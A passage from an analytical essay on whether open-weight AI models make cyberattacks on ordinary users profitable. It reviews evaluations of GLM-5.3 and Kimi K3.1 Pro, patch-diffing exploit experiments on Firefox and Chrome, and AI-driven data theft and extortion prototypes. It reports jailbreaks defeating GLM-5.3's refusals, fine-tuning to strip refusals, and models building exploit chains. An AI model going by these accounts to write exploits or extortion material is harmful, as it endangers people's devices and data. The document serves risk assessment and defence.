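Government evaluations support the jump in capability from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues cite a CAISI assessment from 17 September that ranks GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as GLM-5.2 at developing exploits. The main evidence that GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview still comes from Anthropic. As a rough cross-check, Z.ai measured GLM-5.3 at 54.4% on ExploitBench, and CAISI measured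 Mythos Preview at 57.2%.

### Long intrusions

Open-weight models were further behind at exploitation in the summer, and have since caught up with older frontier models. AISI tests exploitation on simulated networks that it calls cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", is a corporate network of about 20 machines. Breaking through it requires 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model gets ten runs, with a limit on how much text it can process in each.

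GLM-5.2 stalled at about step 11 on average. Kimi K3 reached step 17 and completed the whole attack in one run out of ten. The most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps, and the best two completed it in six and seven runs. AISI notes that stalls are hard to interpret, because a model may lack the hacking skill for the next step or may lose track of a long plan.

In October, Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios modelled on real incidents. The model had to choose its own path, coordinate steps that depended on one another, and recover when something failed. It completed three of the 13 at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) adds that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading closed models. Irregular had first seen this kind of progress in a closed model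 with GPT-5.2, from December 2025. GLM-5.3 may therefore have been further behind closed models at intrusions than at building exploits.

Kimi K3.1 Pro has done better. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) compares the two models on three new ranges with stronger defences than earlier ones. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in a small company network with antivirus software on every machine, Kimi completed all 23 steps in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. In a harder version, where the attacker starts outside the network with no passwords, Kimi finished once in ten attempts and Mythos 5 got no further than step 21, but their average performance was similar.

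The last range has no planted attack path, and reviewers had checked it for known weaknesses. Neither model broke into it in 12 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models did in every run they completed.

With so few attempts, the three-to-two result could easily have been reversed. The ranges also lack human defenders, and a model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. For the teacher, it matters more that AISI didn't test whether Kimi K3.1 Pro can develop exploits. Moonshot says it deliberately weakened that ability before releasing the weights, so the model could match Mythos 5 inside a company network but be well behind it at exploiting a browser.

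### What "match" means

AISI's July estimate of the overall lag is based mostly on a broader test of 70 short tasks, including finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, attacking websites and breaking codes. A technical person with little security experience could do eighteen of the tasks, while eight needed an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, performed like a closed model released five months before it.

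On the 32-step network, GLM-5.2 was almost seven months behind. AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. AISI thought it might be slightly underestimating the open-weight models, because it hadn't tried to maximize their performance. CAISI reached a similar result with its own tests, placing GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6.

The comparisons below measure the lag from one release to the other.

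| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short tasks | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 70 short tasks | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 32-step network | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | almost 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 (weights August 2026) | Complete V8 exploits | Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 4–5 months |
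| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Three new networks | Mythos 5 (June 2026) | about 4½ months |

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines several cyber tests into one index. Its *Open-weight models* reports that in October GLM-5.3 scored where closed models had been six to seven months earlier. Some of the difference from the table may come from the date on which the lag is measured. When GLM-5.3's weights came out, it was four to five months behind Mythos Preview, and by mid-October it was about six months behind because time had passed. For general AI ability, Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months since January, so open-weight models may be relatively weak at hacking.

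A shorter lag doesn't necessarily mean a smaller difference in skill, because closed models have been improving faster. AISI tracks how long a cyber task models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled about every eight months. As The Decoder reported in the spring, the later trend was a doubling about every 4.7 months, even before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 jumped above it. If *L* is the lag and *D* the doubling time, both in months, the frontier model can handle tasks longer by a factor of

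$$2^{L/D}$$

For 2025, a lag of six to ten months and a doubling time of eight months give a skill gap of 1.7 to 2.4 times. For 2026, a lag of four to seven months and a doubling time of 4.7 months give a gap of 1.8 to 2.8 times. By this rough calculation, the gap didn't shrink and may have grown.

An open-weight model that "matches" the frontier is matching closed models that are several months old. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3's 54% is close to Mythos Preview's 57%, but by the time GLM-5.3's weights came out, the strongest closed models were scoring far higher. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, gives the July average for the top US models as 76.2%. By the time Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up with Mythos 5 on network attacks, GPT-6 Astra could already break into a network that neither of them could.

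Premise 2 is false if read literally, because open-weight models aren't close to today's frontier at exploiting vulnerabilities. It would be more accurate to say they are about as good at it as the best closed models were four to seven months earlier, which the evidence supports fairly well for GLM-5.3. This weaker version may be enough for the argument. Mythos Preview could build complete exploits in April, and the existence of a better model now doesn't protect a teacher with an unpatched phone from a model that can do the same.

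The lag gives defenders some time to use the newest closed models to find flaws before criminals have anything as good, which is why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. But the extra time only helps people whose devices receive the fixes. Defenders also have to repeat the work with each new generation of models, and AISI expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models during 2027.

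The published comparisons make open-weight models look too weak in one respect. CAISI switched off the closed models' filters to measure their full ability. A criminal who signs up for one of those models gets it with the filters on and, for some models, has to pass an identity check. The most useful model for a criminal could therefore be an open-weight one with a lower score.

### What changes once the weights are public

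A developer who publishes a model's weights loses the use of filters and bans, and also the ability to withdraw the model. AISI stresses that this is permanent, because people can copy the files and run them on private machines. The developer can't recall those copies if it later discovers that the model is more dangerous than it thought.

Some outside control remains in practice, because these models are large. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on cloud servers with some of the most powerful AI chips available. A criminal without such hardware has to rent it, and the rental company can close the account. But the company may not know what the customer is running, and the customer can take the same files to another company.

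People who download a model's weights also get its trained refusals, but these are poorly suited to preventing exploit development. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests that CAISI gave it, but it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI gave it next. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's scenarios, and Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's. A defender who wants to know whether a flaw is serious asks for the same exploit as an attacker, so a model that refused every such request would be of little use to either.

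Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards, where it had them, 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own models, but that result depends on filters that anyone running an open-weight model could remove.

Z.ai delayed the weights by two weeks for further testing, and at first let only selected security partners use the model's most sensitive functions. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying weights. It also reports that Z.ai said it had added screening for risky requests, monitoring of what the model does, and training to reject malicious tasks.

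The first two work only on Z.ai's own servers, and the restriction to partners did little once the weights were public. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says Z.ai used the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and share the model with almost no conditions. Two weeks also gave the partners little time to get flaws fixed, and even less to get the fixes onto people's phones.

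### Whether developers should release such weights

The general case for open weights has little to do with hacking. AISI lists several benefits, even though it is worried about the risks. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patient data to anyone. Users can adapt the model to a particular task, and the developer can't change it or take it away later. Some AI safety research, including some of AISI's own, requires access to the weights.

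The main argument for open-weight models in cybersecurity is that defenders need capable models too, and many can't get the closed ones. Anthropic and OpenAI require organisations to register before using their strongest models to build exploits. A volunteer who maintains a small open-source program, or a security team in a country that American companies don't serve, may not qualify, but both can get GLM-5.3.

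In July, for example, OpenAI's models tried to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in its defence. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more. Papadatos, of the organisation SaferAI, thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A hospital can't change its methods in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

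I find Papadatos more persuasive about ordinary people. Hugging Face has engineers who can start using a new model during an attack. The teacher has nobody like that and depends on the phone's manufacturer, which probably has access to closed models anyway. Open weights help the teacher mainly through the makers of minor software, such as the one programmer who maintains the camera app, and only if those makers have time to use them.

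Another argument for release is that withholding a model achieves little. A writer for Lawfare calls the attempt to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to focus on securing systems. The release dates partly support this. If Z.ai had never published GLM-5.3, attackers would still have had Kimi K3.1 Pro about ten weeks later, although it may be weaker at building exploits. One company's restraint only delays attackers until another company releases a similar model. But that is also a reason for a rule that covers every company, and few such rules exist. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models for cyber risk don't so far cover open-weight ones.

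Opponents of a ban also point to the lack of visible damage. According to Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?*, Lambert observed that by 6 October, more than a month after the weights were released, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. But a month is a short time, and victims usually can't tell which model wrote an exploit.

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot reduced the offensive abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights, a compromise between releasing the full model and releasing nothing. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes the company's account of how it measured and reduced the model's ability to write working exploits. In principle, this is harder to undo than a refusal, because removing a refusal doesn't restore a skill the model lacks. Someone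 with enough computing power and examples could still try to train the skill back in. It is unclear how much of the skill is gone, since AISI's comparison with Mythos 5 covered network attacks but not exploit development.

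## Turning published security fixes into attacks on users who have not updated

According to premise 3, working exploits for everyday software have become cheap. The best evidence comes from flaws that the software's maker has just fixed. An attacker who starts from a fix doesn't have to search millions of lines of code for the mistake, because someone has already found it and changed the code around it.

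### How a fix gives away the flaw

Suppose a browser reserves space for 100 characters of text but never checks whether a web page sends more. The developers fix this by adding a line that checks the length. Anyone who compares the old and new code can see the added line and guess that longer text triggers a flaw in the old version. Security researchers call this comparison *patch diffing*. It shows an attacker where the flaw is, but using the flaw to take control of the browser is a separate, harder task.

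Open-source browsers are especially exposed because a fix becomes public before the release that delivers it. For the Firefox fixes in Anthropic's study of n-day exploits, the median wait for that release was 19 days. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, tries to keep such fixes inconspicuous. It describes them as ordinary improvements, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), and restricts access to the matching bug reports until most users have updated, according to Braun and Kerschbaumer's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (2026). But the changed code is still public, so anyone who can tell a security fix from a routine change can spot it.

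Microsoft doesn't publish the source code of Windows, so an attacker has to compare the finished programs from before and after an update. Software can turn those programs back into something like source code, but without the names and structure that make code readable. The attacker also can't start until the update is out. With Firefox, the attacker can start before the update is out, when even the most careful user has nothing to install.

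Patch diffing used to take experts a long time, which protected people who updated reasonably soon. WannaCry, ransomware that spread around the world in 2017, struck 59 days after Microsoft fixed the flaw it used. Anthropic also cites a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, in which attackers needed a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 n-days.

### Anthropic's tests on Firefox and Windows

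In June 2026 Anthropic measured how much of the experts' work a model could do. For Firefox, it chose 18 fixes to the JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs the programs inside web pages. For each fix, the model received the changed code, the affected component's name, Mozilla's severity rating, and copies of the engine from before and after the fix. Anthropic removed Mozilla's *regression test*, which checks whether an old flaw has come back, because it can reveal how to trigger the flaw.

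The model first had to write an input that crashed the old engine but not the repaired one, which proved it had found the right flaw. Mythos Preview did this for 14 of the 18 fixes, 13 of them within 40 minutes. It then had to turn the crash into an exploit that read a secret from a file the engine wasn't supposed to reach. Mythos Preview built eight such exploits in about 12 hours, the first in just under an hour. Opus 4.8 produced crashes for 11 of the fixes but only two exploits, so the models differed much more in exploiting flaws than in finding them.

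Anthropic ran these tests on fixes that had been public for at least 90 days. Someone using Mythos Preview when the first of the exploited fixes appeared would have had an exploit about 18 days before Firefox users received the fix.

The Windows test used 21 flaws in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Mythos Preview crashed Windows with 18 of them and built complete exploit chains from eight. Each chain gave full control of the machine to an account with few rights. The eight chains cost $15,700 in model use, or about $2,000 each. No other model in the test built a complete chain. The models could not have recalled the flaws from training, because all 21 dated from after their training data ended.

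Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview produced crashes for 13 of those, and a full exploit chain for one that Microsoft had rated unlikely to be exploited. An organisation that uses these ratings to decide which updates can wait may be putting off the wrong ones.

Neither test was a complete attack on the retired teacher. The Firefox exploits ran against the JavaScript engine alone, without the sandbox that surrounds it in the full browser. The Windows chains started from an account on the machine, so an attacker would first need another way in, such as a browser exploit or a malicious attachment. Criminals also had no access to Mythos Preview.

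Anthropic went somewhat beyond its results when it concluded that a lone operator with no special expertise could now turn a month's fixes into exploits in one afternoon. The Firefox exploits took 12 hours, and Anthropic's researchers had already built and refined the system that ran the model and checked its work.

### Epoch AI's attack on Firefox

Four months later, in an Epoch AI experiment, Ament and colleagues tested a whole browser with GLM-5.3, a model that anyone can download. To imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, they gave the model a particular version of Firefox, a few simple tools, and the information that was public on the day that version came out.

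They told the model to look for fixes that hadn't yet reached the stable release. KIberblick reports that the model then worked without help. It had to recognise which code changes were security fixes, choose the flaws to use and build the attack. The goal was a web page that steals a file from the visitor's computer as soon as the page loads. An attacker with that ability could also steal saved passwords, or the cookies that keep someone logged in to a website.

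GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions of Firefox that were current between 17 September and 26 October 2026. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours for each attempt, and the fastest success took about 12. The computing for each version cost about $1,000.

Each of these versions was the newest available at the time. A teacher who installed every update on the day it came out would still have been vulnerable, because the fix was in the public code but not yet in any finished release.

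How long would such an attacker stay ahead of Firefox's updates? Six versions in 40 days means a new one about every 6.7 days. If *T* is the time between releases and *d* is the time needed to build an exploit, and the attacker starts on the day of each release, the share of the time in which a working exploit exists for the newest version is

$$\frac{T-d}{T}$$

If *T* is 6.7 days and *d* is between half a day and two days, this comes to between 70% and 93%. This assumes the attacker succeeds every time, as GLM-5.3 did in these six cases.

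The next release protects only people who install it. Firefox downloads updates automatically but must restart to apply them, so someone who leaves the browser open for three weeks stays vulnerable throughout. Other devices may be exposed for much longer. According to KIberblick, the researchers were especially worried about routers and phone operating systems, whose updates often take weeks or months.

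### What the $1,000 leaves out

The $1,000 covers only the final attack on each version. Ament and colleagues spent a total of more than $100,000 on model use for Firefox, including preliminary tests and work on a realistic offline environment. That is about $17,000 for each of the six versions, not counting the researchers' time. A criminal could skip some of the preparation, because it served the experiment more than the attack, but would probably have false starts too.

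Even $17,000 is far less than the $250,000 price put on a Chrome chain, though Chrome exploits should be worth more because Chrome has many more users. The exploit kits of the early 2010s are a better comparison, because criminals used them on the general public. At $1,000 per version and one version every 6.7 days, keeping a Firefox attack working for a year would cost about $55,000. Blackhole rented for about $1,500 a year, so a developer charging the same would cover that cost with 37 customers. If the $1,000 figure held up outside the laboratory, Firefox exploits would return to the price range in which criminals once used them on ordinary people.

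The researchers' expertise is harder to price. They knew how to set up the test and how to tell whether an attack had worked, which a beginner might not know. But one skilled person can prepare the setup and rent it to others, as the developers of exploit kits did, so the need for expertise protects people less than it seems to.

The experiment also did not test attacks on real users. A page that works in an offline copy of Firefox may fail on computers with other settings or security software, and repeated crashes could alert Mozilla. Ament and colleagues do not say whether open-weight models will help attackers more than defenders overall.

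The researchers described the task as a security exercise but otherwise behaved like attackers, and neither Z.ai nor any other provider running the model refused or blocked them. An attacker whose requests were refused could modify a private copy of the model to stop it refusing. Antipov (2026), in *Китайцы выложили в открытый доступ карманную фабрику цифрового оружия*, reports that Anthropic did this to GLM-5.3 for about $4,400 in computing, and that the modified model was almost as capable as before. An attacker would pay this only once, however many exploits they then used the model to build.

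### Why one flaw was not enough

An attacker who exploits a flaw in the JavaScript engine is still confined to the sandbox and needs a second flaw to escape it and read the user's files. Some of Anthropic's earlier Firefox exploits had no sandbox escape and worked only because the researchers had removed the sandbox from their test environment.

GLM-5.3 hit the same barrier. In one attempt described by Ament and colleagues, it identified a fix for a memory flaw and found a way to read and change memory inside the browser, but still couldn't open the target file. It investigated crashes, dropped several approaches and added further stages until the attack worked.

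On the most recent Firefox versions, every successful attack combined a flaw revealed by a published fix with a zero-day, a flaw that nobody had published. The model rediscovered the zero-day on its own in each attempt. The experiment is therefore only partly about the patch gap.

Epoch AI reported the unpublished flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October, breaking the exploit chains that depended on it. KIberblick calls it an open question whether similar attacks work against Firefox 159, and quotes the researchers' view that the fix makes them "at least substantially more difficult". The successes on the recent versions all relied on the same weakness, so they are weaker evidence about future versions than the same number of unrelated successes would be.

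There may well be other flaws like this one. Firefox's developers had been searching for flaws with models from Anthropic and OpenAI since February, and this one was still open in October. But when a free model finds a flaw in every attempt, Mozilla can find it too by running the same model, so flaws this easy to find should become rarer. The next chain will probably cost more than $1,000, though perhaps not much more.

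### Chrome for $100,000 or $20.40

Ament and colleagues tried similar attacks on Google Chrome and spent around $100,000 on computing without success. As of October, this was the best public test of an open-weight model against an up-to-date Chrome. The failure matters a great deal for premise 3, because Chrome has far more users than Firefox, which has about 200 million.

The researchers don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe from such models. Better instructions or a more capable model might have succeeded, and they mentioned Kimi K3.1 Pro as a candidate. That model now seems less likely to succeed, because Moonshot weakened its ability to write exploits before publishing its weights.

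*Claude Builds Five Exploit Chains Across Major Platforms* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude, a closed model, escaped Chrome's sandbox in controlled tests and also built exploit chains against Safari, Windows and Linux. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, one of them might do the same in the first half of 2027.

Antipov reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, built a Chrome exploit chain for $20.40. The model ran for eight hours and needed about 20 minutes of a researcher's attention. This much cheaper result seems to contradict Epoch AI's failure.

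The two models had different tasks. Anthropic's researcher gave GLM-5.3 Flash information about two known vulnerabilities, including a documented flaw in Chrome, and the model had to exploit both and chain the exploits together. In Epoch AI's experiment, GLM-5.3 had to find the flaws itself, and the attack had to work on the version of Chrome that people were using at the time. The $20.40 is the cost of assembling a chain after someone has picked out suitable flaws, while Epoch AI's $100,000 was spent largely on an unsuccessful search for them.

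It is also unclear whether the $20.40 chain would have given an attacker access to a visitor's files. The chain got past pointer authentication, a processor feature that makes it harder to hijack a program by altering addresses in its memory, but escaping the sandbox is a separate step.

A chain built from known flaws is of little use against an up-to-date copy of Chrome, but many desktop programs contain Chrome's engine, and the chain may work on those whose copy is old. VPN Central's *Researcher says Claude Opus helped build a working Chrome exploit chain* describes an attack on the outdated copy in the chat program Discord, using a flaw that Google had already fixed in Chrome in April 2026. A person guided the model closely and corrected it many times, so the attack was not automated. The teacher could keep Chrome fully updated and still have the flaw in a chat program, where only the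 program's maker can supply the fix.

So premise 3 holds for Firefox during those weeks, at least under laboratory conditions. The public experiments with open-weight models don't yet support it for an up-to-date Chrome. Programs with outdated browser engines are probably easier targets than either browser, but nobody has tested them as systematically.

### Mozilla's response

Antipov (2026), in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*, reports that Mozilla found signs that GLM-5.3 can use published fixes to exploit some flaws, including flaws that only stronger models had been able to find. A defender who uses a stronger model to find and fix a flaw can therefore help an attacker with a weaker one, because the published fix reveals the flaw, and finding it was the hard part.

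Attackers also have many more fixes to learn from. Since February, Mozilla has released more than seven times as many security fixes for Firefox as in the same period of 2025. Arghire (2026), in *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*, counts 167 in Firefox 159 alone. According to Braun and Kerschbaumer, Mozilla now issues a separate notice for each memory flaw it finds internally instead of grouping them, so the published totals somewhat exaggerate the increase. Each fix permanently removes a flaw for people who update, but until the release comes out, attackers could also use the fix as a starting point for an attack.

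Besides moving to weekly updates, Mozilla has gone back to keeping regression tests secret until the fix is released. This will probably help only a little against the strongest models, since Mythos Preview still located most of the flaws when Anthropic withheld the same kind of test. Secrecy may help more against weaker models, which have more trouble working out how to trigger a flaw.

Mozilla's newest idea is to publish fixes for different layers of protection at different times. An attacker can learn both parts of an exploit chain if fixes for the JavaScript engine and the sandbox appear in the same week. If Mozilla publishes the engine fixes first and waits until users have them before publishing the sandbox fixes, the attacker gets only one part at a time. Ament and colleagues made a similar recommendation.

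Staggered fixes wouldn't have stopped the attacks on the most recent Firefox versions, since GLM-5.3 found the unpublished flaw by itself. But with staggered fixes, attackers would have to find such a flaw, which is harder than reading a fix, and a weaker model might have failed to find one.

Staggering fixes also means that anyone who has independently found a sandbox flaw can keep exploiting it while the finished fix is held back. Antipov reports that Mozilla doesn't want the new system to slow down repairs and hasn't said when the system will start. Bobby Holley, the Mozilla engineer who explained the plan, says it requires coordination between several development processes. Browsers still need several days of testing before each release, while GLM-5.3 built an attack in at most two days.

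## Earning more from each victim and attacking little-used software

An attacker who breaks into computers through Firefox still has to make money from the victims. Most visitors to the malicious page will be like the retired teacher, with modest savings and files that no stranger would buy. Premise 4 is that what an attacker can take from such a person is worth more than the attack still costs. AI could raise the attacker's income in two ways. A model could read everything on a device and find what its owner would pay most to protect, or it could search for flaws in software with so few users that human attackers never bothered with it.

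Carlini and colleagues tested both approaches in early 2025. Models have since become more capable and cheaper, so an attacker could probably do more now, and for less money, than their results suggest.

### Reading a victim's files

Carlini and colleagues used the emails of Enron, an American energy company, as a stand-in for the contents of hacked computers. The public collection holds about half a million messages sent or received by 150 employees. They compared language models with a standard Google tool that companies use to find sensitive data in their own files. The tool found slightly more than 300 passwords, and just under 70% of what it reported was correct. A language model found over 600, with more than 95% correct.

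The tool cost $1.50 to run and the cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100. Carlini and colleagues calculated that the models were worth the extra money if a stolen password would bring in more than $0.40, or a card number more than $4.48. These thresholds leave out the cost of weeding out false alarms. They also don't apply to a phone hacked today, because people email passwords far less often than Enron employees did.

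The gap was wider in some other languages. When the researchers translated a sample of the documents, the tool found only 21 passwords in Arabic, Bengali or Mandarin, less than a tenth of its English count, while the language model's count changed by no more than 6%. Speakers of those languages had some accidental protection from automated searches, which language models remove.

Finding material for blackmail is harder, because the evidence may be spread over hundreds of harmless messages. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed model from Anthropic, all of one employee's emails at a time and asked it to describe everyone that person wrote to. It correctly worked out that one man was having an affair with a coworker. He discussed groceries and errands with one woman, apparently his wife, and arranged secret meetings with the coworker. A keyword search would probably miss this.

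Models can also search photographs and recordings. One of the researchers had an open-weight model describe 540 photos from a year of phone use, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then summarised the descriptions. The summary included relatives' names, dates of birth and addresses, and medical information from a photographed invoice. The teacher's phone could easily hold similar pictures. The test covered only one person's phone, so it doesn't show how many people keep something a criminal could use.

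### What a search costs

An attacker pays for the search again with each victim, even if it finds nothing. The table shows the costs Carlini and colleagues reported and the cost per find calculated from them.

| Material | Cost of search | Useful finds | Cost per find |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Enron emails, for passwords | $60–100 | over 600 | 10–17 cents |
| Enron emails, for relationships | several thousand dollars | 1 affair | several thousand dollars |
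| 23 hours of Enron phone calls | up to $15 | 3 incriminating conversations | up to $5 |
| 1 million images from the web | about $10,000 | 12 with real financial details | about $830 |

The phone calls incriminated the company, which is a different kind of target from the teacher, so their apparent value for money may not carry over to individuals. Searching for private secrets was expensive. If "several thousand dollars" means $3,000, investigating each of the 150 employees cost $20, and 149 of those searches found no affair.

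Suppose a search costs *c* per person, a share *s* of people have a secret worth demanding money for, a share *r* of those people pay, and the average payment is *D*. The search pays for itself only if

$$s \times r \times D > c$$

With *c* at $20 and *s* at 1 in 150, *r* times *D* has to exceed $3,000. If one victim in ten pays, the payment has to be more than $30,000, which the teacher doesn't have.

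Carlini and colleagues agreed that their attacks were still too expensive in 2025, but they expected this to change. They put the fall in the price of a given level of AI performance at between 9 and 900 times over the previous three years, depending on the task. If the price falls by a factor *f* in three years and keeps falling at that rate, then after *t* years it has fallen by

$$f^{\,t/3}$$

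For the year and a half to late 2026, this comes to between 3 and 30 times. The $20 search would now cost between $0.67 and $6.70, and the payment needed from one victim in ten would be between $1,000 and $10,000. The teacher could afford the lower figure. The payment needed could be lower still, because an affair is only one kind of secret and a personal phone holds more private material than a work mailbox. But these figures are extrapolated from a single discovery, so the true ones could easily be several times higher or lower.

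In 2025 only Claude 3.5 Sonnet could reliably find the affair, so an attacker would have had to send the stolen emails to Anthropic, which could have noticed. The best open-weight models of 2026 are much more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and an attacker can run them privately.

An attacker might even avoid paying for the computing. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) that runs open-weight models on the computers it takes over. The paper puts the attacker's extra cost for each new infection at zero. The victim's machine must be able to run a capable model, though, and the teacher's old phone can't. Carlini and colleagues suggest that defenders check devices for programs that run language models. Attackers could respond by sending the files elsewhere for analysis, but that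 is slower and easier to detect.

### A prototype of automated extortion

*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that automates most of an extortion attack. The prototype contains written instructions instead of the finished malicious code found in ordinary ransomware, and a language model on another computer turns those instructions into code suited to the victim's machine. The model surveys the victim's machine, picks out files that look sensitive, chooses whether to steal, encrypt or destroy them, and writes the ransom note.

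The New York University researchers used two open-weight models from OpenAI, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. They tried the prototype on a personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller, with ten sets of files for each. Every set had 200 to 500 files, ten of them sensitive. On the personal computer, the smaller model identified 78% of the sensitive files and the larger one 83%. Both models always chose to steal the files on that machine, and the theft succeeded in 50% of the smaller model's runs and 70% of the larger one's.

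This test was easier than searching a real computer because the models chose files from a list of names, and the planted files had revealing names like "Family_SSN_List" and "iCloud_Passwords_Export". The teacher's most damaging document might have an uninformative name like "scan 14".

The larger model often refused to open private files. On the personal computer, it completed that step in 20% of runs, compared with 90% for the smaller model. Raz and colleagues report that the prototype always produced a personalised note, but in one company server run that they examined closely, the note lacked personal details because of a refusal. An attacker could use the smaller model or train the larger one not to refuse.

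Raz and colleagues estimate that a complete run costs about $0.70 at the commercial price of GPT-5, a closed model from OpenAI, and could cost almost nothing with a small open-weight model. A run uses about 23,000 tokens (word fragments), so $0.70 works out to about $30 per million tokens. Carlini and colleagues paid $3 per million for the text they gave a closed model. Text that a model writes costs more than text it reads, but $0.70 still looks high. However, reading years of someone's messages would take more than 23,000 tokens.

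Raz and colleagues conclude from these costs that gangs could profit from smaller victims who were previously not worth the effort. They point out that the average ransom exceeded $2 million by 2025 because gangs concentrated on large organisations, and that automation removes the need for skilled staff on each attack. The prototype supports the point about staff, but it doesn't test the conclusion, because it starts on an infected machine and ends with the ransom note, leaving out the work of breaking in, negotiating and collecting the money. A gang would also need 2,000 people to pay $1,000 each to match one $2 million ransom.

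### Whether victims would pay

*STRIKE* (2026), a classification of cybercrime, notes that early ransomware targeted individuals, often by locking the screen. Backups have since weakened this threat. As Carlini and colleagues acknowledge, someone with a backup can restore the files, and someone who keeps everything in the cloud loses little when a criminal encrypts their laptop.

Neither helps against a threat to publish. If the teacher's private messages are in the cloud, the thief may be able to read them there, because the phone is already logged in. Carlini and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, a logged-in Facebook test account, and it read conversations, looked at pictures and sent a message. Gangs that attack companies already combine encryption with threats to publish stolen data. So backups reduce the income from ordinary ransomware but do little against tailored blackmail.

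It is harder to say whether people would pay a blackmailer, and neither research team tried to find out. A threat to send something to the victim's spouse is believable because it takes only one email. The promise to stay silent after being paid is much less believable, because the victim can't check that the thief has deleted every copy, and the thief can ask for more money next month.

Victims who pay to recover encrypted files can at least see whether they get them back, but *STRIKE* reports that the files often stay unrecoverable after payment. Automation could make this worse. The smaller model in *Ransomware 3.0* encrypted files in eight runs, but its code followed the intended method in only one. Most of the mistakes were reversible, but Raz and colleagues warn that some could permanently destroy the files. If victims learn that paying doesn't work, fewer will pay.

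Models also misclassify what they find. Of the 210 web images that a model flagged as financially sensitive, 187 were harmless, such as stock photos of credit cards. Carlini and colleagues argue that errors matter little to criminals, since an attack that fails 10% of the time loses only 10% of its value. That seems right for a theft that fails unnoticed. But someone blackmailed over an affair that never happened has no reason to pay and good reason to go to the police, who may then warn others.

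Even with a persuasive threat, an attacker also can't extract money that the victim doesn't have. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* reports a strong consensus among experts that ransoms depend on the victim's finances, backups and insurance, and hardly at all on the attacker's skill. The experts were considering companies with revenues of $10 million to $50 million, but individuals must also be limited by what they can afford.

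Those who expected AI to help at all thought it would find more damaging data and estimate more accurately what a victim could afford. Better estimates could matter a lot with ordinary people. Suppose three victims would pay at most $300, $500 and $900. If the attacker has to demand the same sum from everyone, the best choice is $500, which two victims would pay, for a total of $1,000. An attacker who has read their bank statements can ask each for the maximum and collect $1,700, which is 70% more from the same victims.

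A thief with access to a victim's bank account might transfer money directly instead of resorting to blackmail. Carlini and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet operate a large international bank's website through code injected into the page, and it filled in a $500 transfer at a cost of about $3. The experiment suggests that a model can operate an unfamiliar banking site cheaply. However, the same attack on a real customer would have failed because the bank requires a second confirmation before it sends money to a new recipient.

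### Software with few users

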